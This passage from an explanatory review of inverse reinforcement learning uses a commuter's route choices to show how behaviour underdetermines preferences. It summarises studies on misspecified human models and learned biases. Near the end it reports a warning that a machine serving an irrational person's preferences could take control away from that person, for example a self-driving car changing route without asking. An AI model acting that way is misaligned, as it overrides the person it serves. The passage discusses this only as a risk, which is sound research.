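| Dislike of motorways | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| Delay in jams counts five times | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| False belief, wants a long journey, picks badly | 73% | 27% | 35% |

The sign and the traffic statistics together would distinguish the false belief, the dislike of motorways and the extra weight on jams. But no experiment could distinguish the commuter who wants a short journey from the one who wants a long journey and picks badly, because both commuters make the same choices in every situation.

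The commuter's choices also can't show whether the extra weight on jams is a preference or a mistake. The commuter might hate sitting in traffic, or might exaggerate a small risk of one. Someone choosing a route on the commuter's behalf should respect a hatred of traffic but correct for an exaggerated risk.

### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, does not solve this problem.

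Some of the pairs that fit are absurd:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner maximises the immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner minimises the immediate reward.

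Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has four steps:

1. A short program can turn any pair that fits into the observed behaviour by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into each of the absurd pairs. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
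3. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner reverse it back, adds almost nothing to the program. A sensible pair with reward r is therefore about as simple as a pair with reward −r.
4. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are.

The first three steps are proofs that assume the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. Even without the fourth step, the third is a serious problem, because an agent that maximises −r does the worst possible thing by the person's own standards.

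Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because running the planner that ignores the reward takes no longer than computing the behaviour itself. More data doesn't help either, even from new environments, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. In the earlier case of potential shaping, a second environment could remove the ambiguity only because the observer knew how the agent chose.

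### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The result therefore does not rule out inferring preferences with fairly modest assumptions. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the commuter who wants a long journey, but it does not settle whether the extra weight on jams is a mistake.

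Speech is another source of evidence. The commuter could say, "I don't mind motorways, but they're always jammed." Formally, though, speech is more behaviour, and a planner could produce any sentence from any reward. To use it as evidence, the observer has to assume that people are reasonably honest and know their own minds. This is often plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers about their values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated people partly because researchers who misunderstand the biases in what people report will also be wrong about the true rewards against which they test a method.

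An observer who knows what someone wants in one task can use that knowledge to learn how the person makes decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025) that takes this approach. The researchers assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By fixing this reward and restricting the form that beliefs could take, they could infer how servers believed serve direction affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. That conclusion depends on the assumed reward, since a player who chose some serves to tire an opponent for later games would also appear to have false beliefs. Rawat and Rust also describe laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues (2025) in which people made suboptimal choices because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule, the correct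 way to update probabilities on new evidence.

### Randomness, patience, beliefs and bias

An observer who wants the reward has to deal with four unknowns about the person:

- *Randomness.* A wrong temperature α changes only the scale of the recovered reward.
- *Patience.* A wrong γ distorts the recovered reward, as it did in the myopic model of Zurcher. A single γ may not describe people at all. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. No constant discount factor produces this reversal.
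- *Beliefs.* With ten states and five actions, there are 50 rewards, but a person's beliefs about where each action leads contain 450 independent probabilities. The policy supplies only 40 numbers. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods which learn directly from recorded transitions make the same assumption implicitly.
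- *Systematic bias.* People also make predictable mistakes when they plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

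### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's way of planning along with the reward. They simulated 12 demonstrators on random grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six of the demonstrators had no random noise: one optimal, one short-sighted, two prone to temptation, one overconfident and one underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these.

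Each method learned from 8,000 demonstrated policies. Some assumed that the demonstrator was optimal or followed the softmax rule. Others learned the demonstrator's biases, either from 7,000 tasks with known rewards or by starting with an optimal planner and adjusting it to fit the demonstrations. The table shows the true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The columns for demonstrators with and without noise are averages of the published figures.

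| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume a softmax demonstrator | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn biases from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn biases, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn biases from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning, assuming an optimal demonstrator | 96 | 48 | 72 |

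All the methods except exact planning used a neural network that only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the biases helps. With the optimal demonstrator, exact planning scored 98 per cent and the method that used known rewards scored 87 per cent, but exact planning had the right model of that demonstrator. With noisy demonstrators, exact planning scored about half as much as the methods that learned biases, so a wrong assumption about noise can lower the score far more than approximate planning does.

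Nothing in the method that learned from scratch favoured a planner that maximises r over one that minimises −r, and the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it predicted actions best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions. Exact planning inferred the best reward but predicted only 26 per cent. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which makes the demonstrator's choice hard to predict. When a method learns the planner as well as the reward, accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that it has found the right reward, even if the predictions are made in a changed environment.

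### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person will be perfect, so the size of the resulting error matters. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a wrong model still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This happens when the person's actual behaviour is what the model would predict for some other reward with the same ranking. A wrong α meets this condition because it only rescales the reward. The commuter's false belief does not, because the wrongly inferred dislike of motorways reverses the ranking of the two roads.

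In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the model of how a demonstrator chooses can cause very large errors in the recovered reward. They measured the reward error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically.

This can happen in the two-state example if the agent's γ is 0.901 and the observer assumes 0.9. Shaping based on γ = 0.9 doesn't change how well a reward fits, so the observer could choose a reward that includes a potential of 500 in A and −500 in B. Under the agent's real γ, this reward makes it best to stay in A for ever, although B is the better state. An anchor or a penalty on large rewards would rule out a potential this extreme.

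Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that exactly one reward fits best. They first proved that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs very slightly from the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. However, to construct this demonstrator they had to change its behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

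They then proved a bound for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which is zero when the policies are identical. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value halves the bound on the typical error.

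Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause, but the bound is loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, it allows a divergence of about 9. For comparison, the divergence between choosing a road 73 per cent of the time and choosing it half the time is 0.11.

The experiments support the hopeful view, but only for simple rewards. In three grid worlds, the only unknown was the reward at a goal, and the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. The error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence. Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimated position became steadily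 more accurate as the researchers made their model more like the players' actual behaviour. Having only one unknown number leaves little room for the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate studied. They also object that the best-fitting reward is usually not unique, and that the distance between reward parameters is a poor measure of error, because a tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

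### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A known bias can make the reward easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality by changing parts of the Bellman equation, such as the discount factor or the transition probabilities. They tested each kind in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the type and strength of the bias, seven of the eight could reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses.

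In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. With this driver, the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 50 per cent.

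These gains require a roughly correct model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as softmax agents, the results could be worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations. But in many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed the softmax rule.

People who are still learning a task are harder to model because their behaviour changes over time. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) tested this in a grid world, with 150 runs for each kind of wrong model. An observer who assumed that a learner's behaviour was fixed gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4 per cent. An observer who allowed for learning but had the wrong setting for the learning rule often reached at least 20 per cent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel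 Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers learners whose average shortfall from the best policy disappears over time, and learners who gradually become softmax agents. It gives theoretical guarantees for some methods of inferring a learner's reward and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### What each use of demonstrations requires

How much of this uncertainty matters depends on what the demonstrations are for. The commuter's choices could serve three purposes.

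A navigation app that suggests the commuter's usual route only needs the policy, which is to take the side road 73 per cent of the time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions if it is used only for imitation. The app can also predict the effect of some changes. If a diversion adds five minutes to the side road and the app knows that α is 10 minutes, all four explanations predict that the commuter will take it 62 per cent of the time.

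Suppose a self-driving car now chooses the route and has accurate data on how rare jams are. If the commuter avoids the motorway because of a false belief about jams, taking it saves six minutes a day on average. If the commuter dislikes motorways, taking one is as bad as adding 10 minutes to the journey. Choosing the better route requires knowing which explanation is right, but not the whole reward function. For instance, the value of being at the office doesn't affect the choice, because both roads lead there, but it would matter if the commuter could also work from home.

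The car could show the commuter the traffic statistics and see whether the choice changes. Taking the motorway without asking would be riskier. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person, and the car might do so because it had inferred a preference wrongly.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar risk for self-driving cars that learn from city drivers. If the learned reward mixes drivers' preferences with city traffic conditions, the car may drive badly in the countryside. Rawat and Rust also cite a successful prediction about new conditions. In Todd and Wolpin's 2006 study of a school subsidy in Mexico, a model fitted to families without the subsidy accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the behaviour of families who received it.

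Suppose the commuter starts sharing the car with a neighbour who takes the motorway 88 per cent of the time, and they want the route with the greater total benefit. The commuter's choices imply a 10-minute preference for the side road. The neighbour's choices imply a 20-minute preference for the motorway if the neighbour's α is 10, but only an 8-minute preference if it is 4. The motorway is therefore better for the pair if the neighbour's α is 10, and the side road is better if it is 4.

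Watching how the neighbour responds to a five-minute diversion would reveal α, measured in minutes. Minutes give a common scale only if a minute matters equally to both people, and their separate choices of road cannot show whether it does. One might lose pay for arriving late while the other only gets bored. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. The two commuters would have to agree how to weigh one person's time against the other's.
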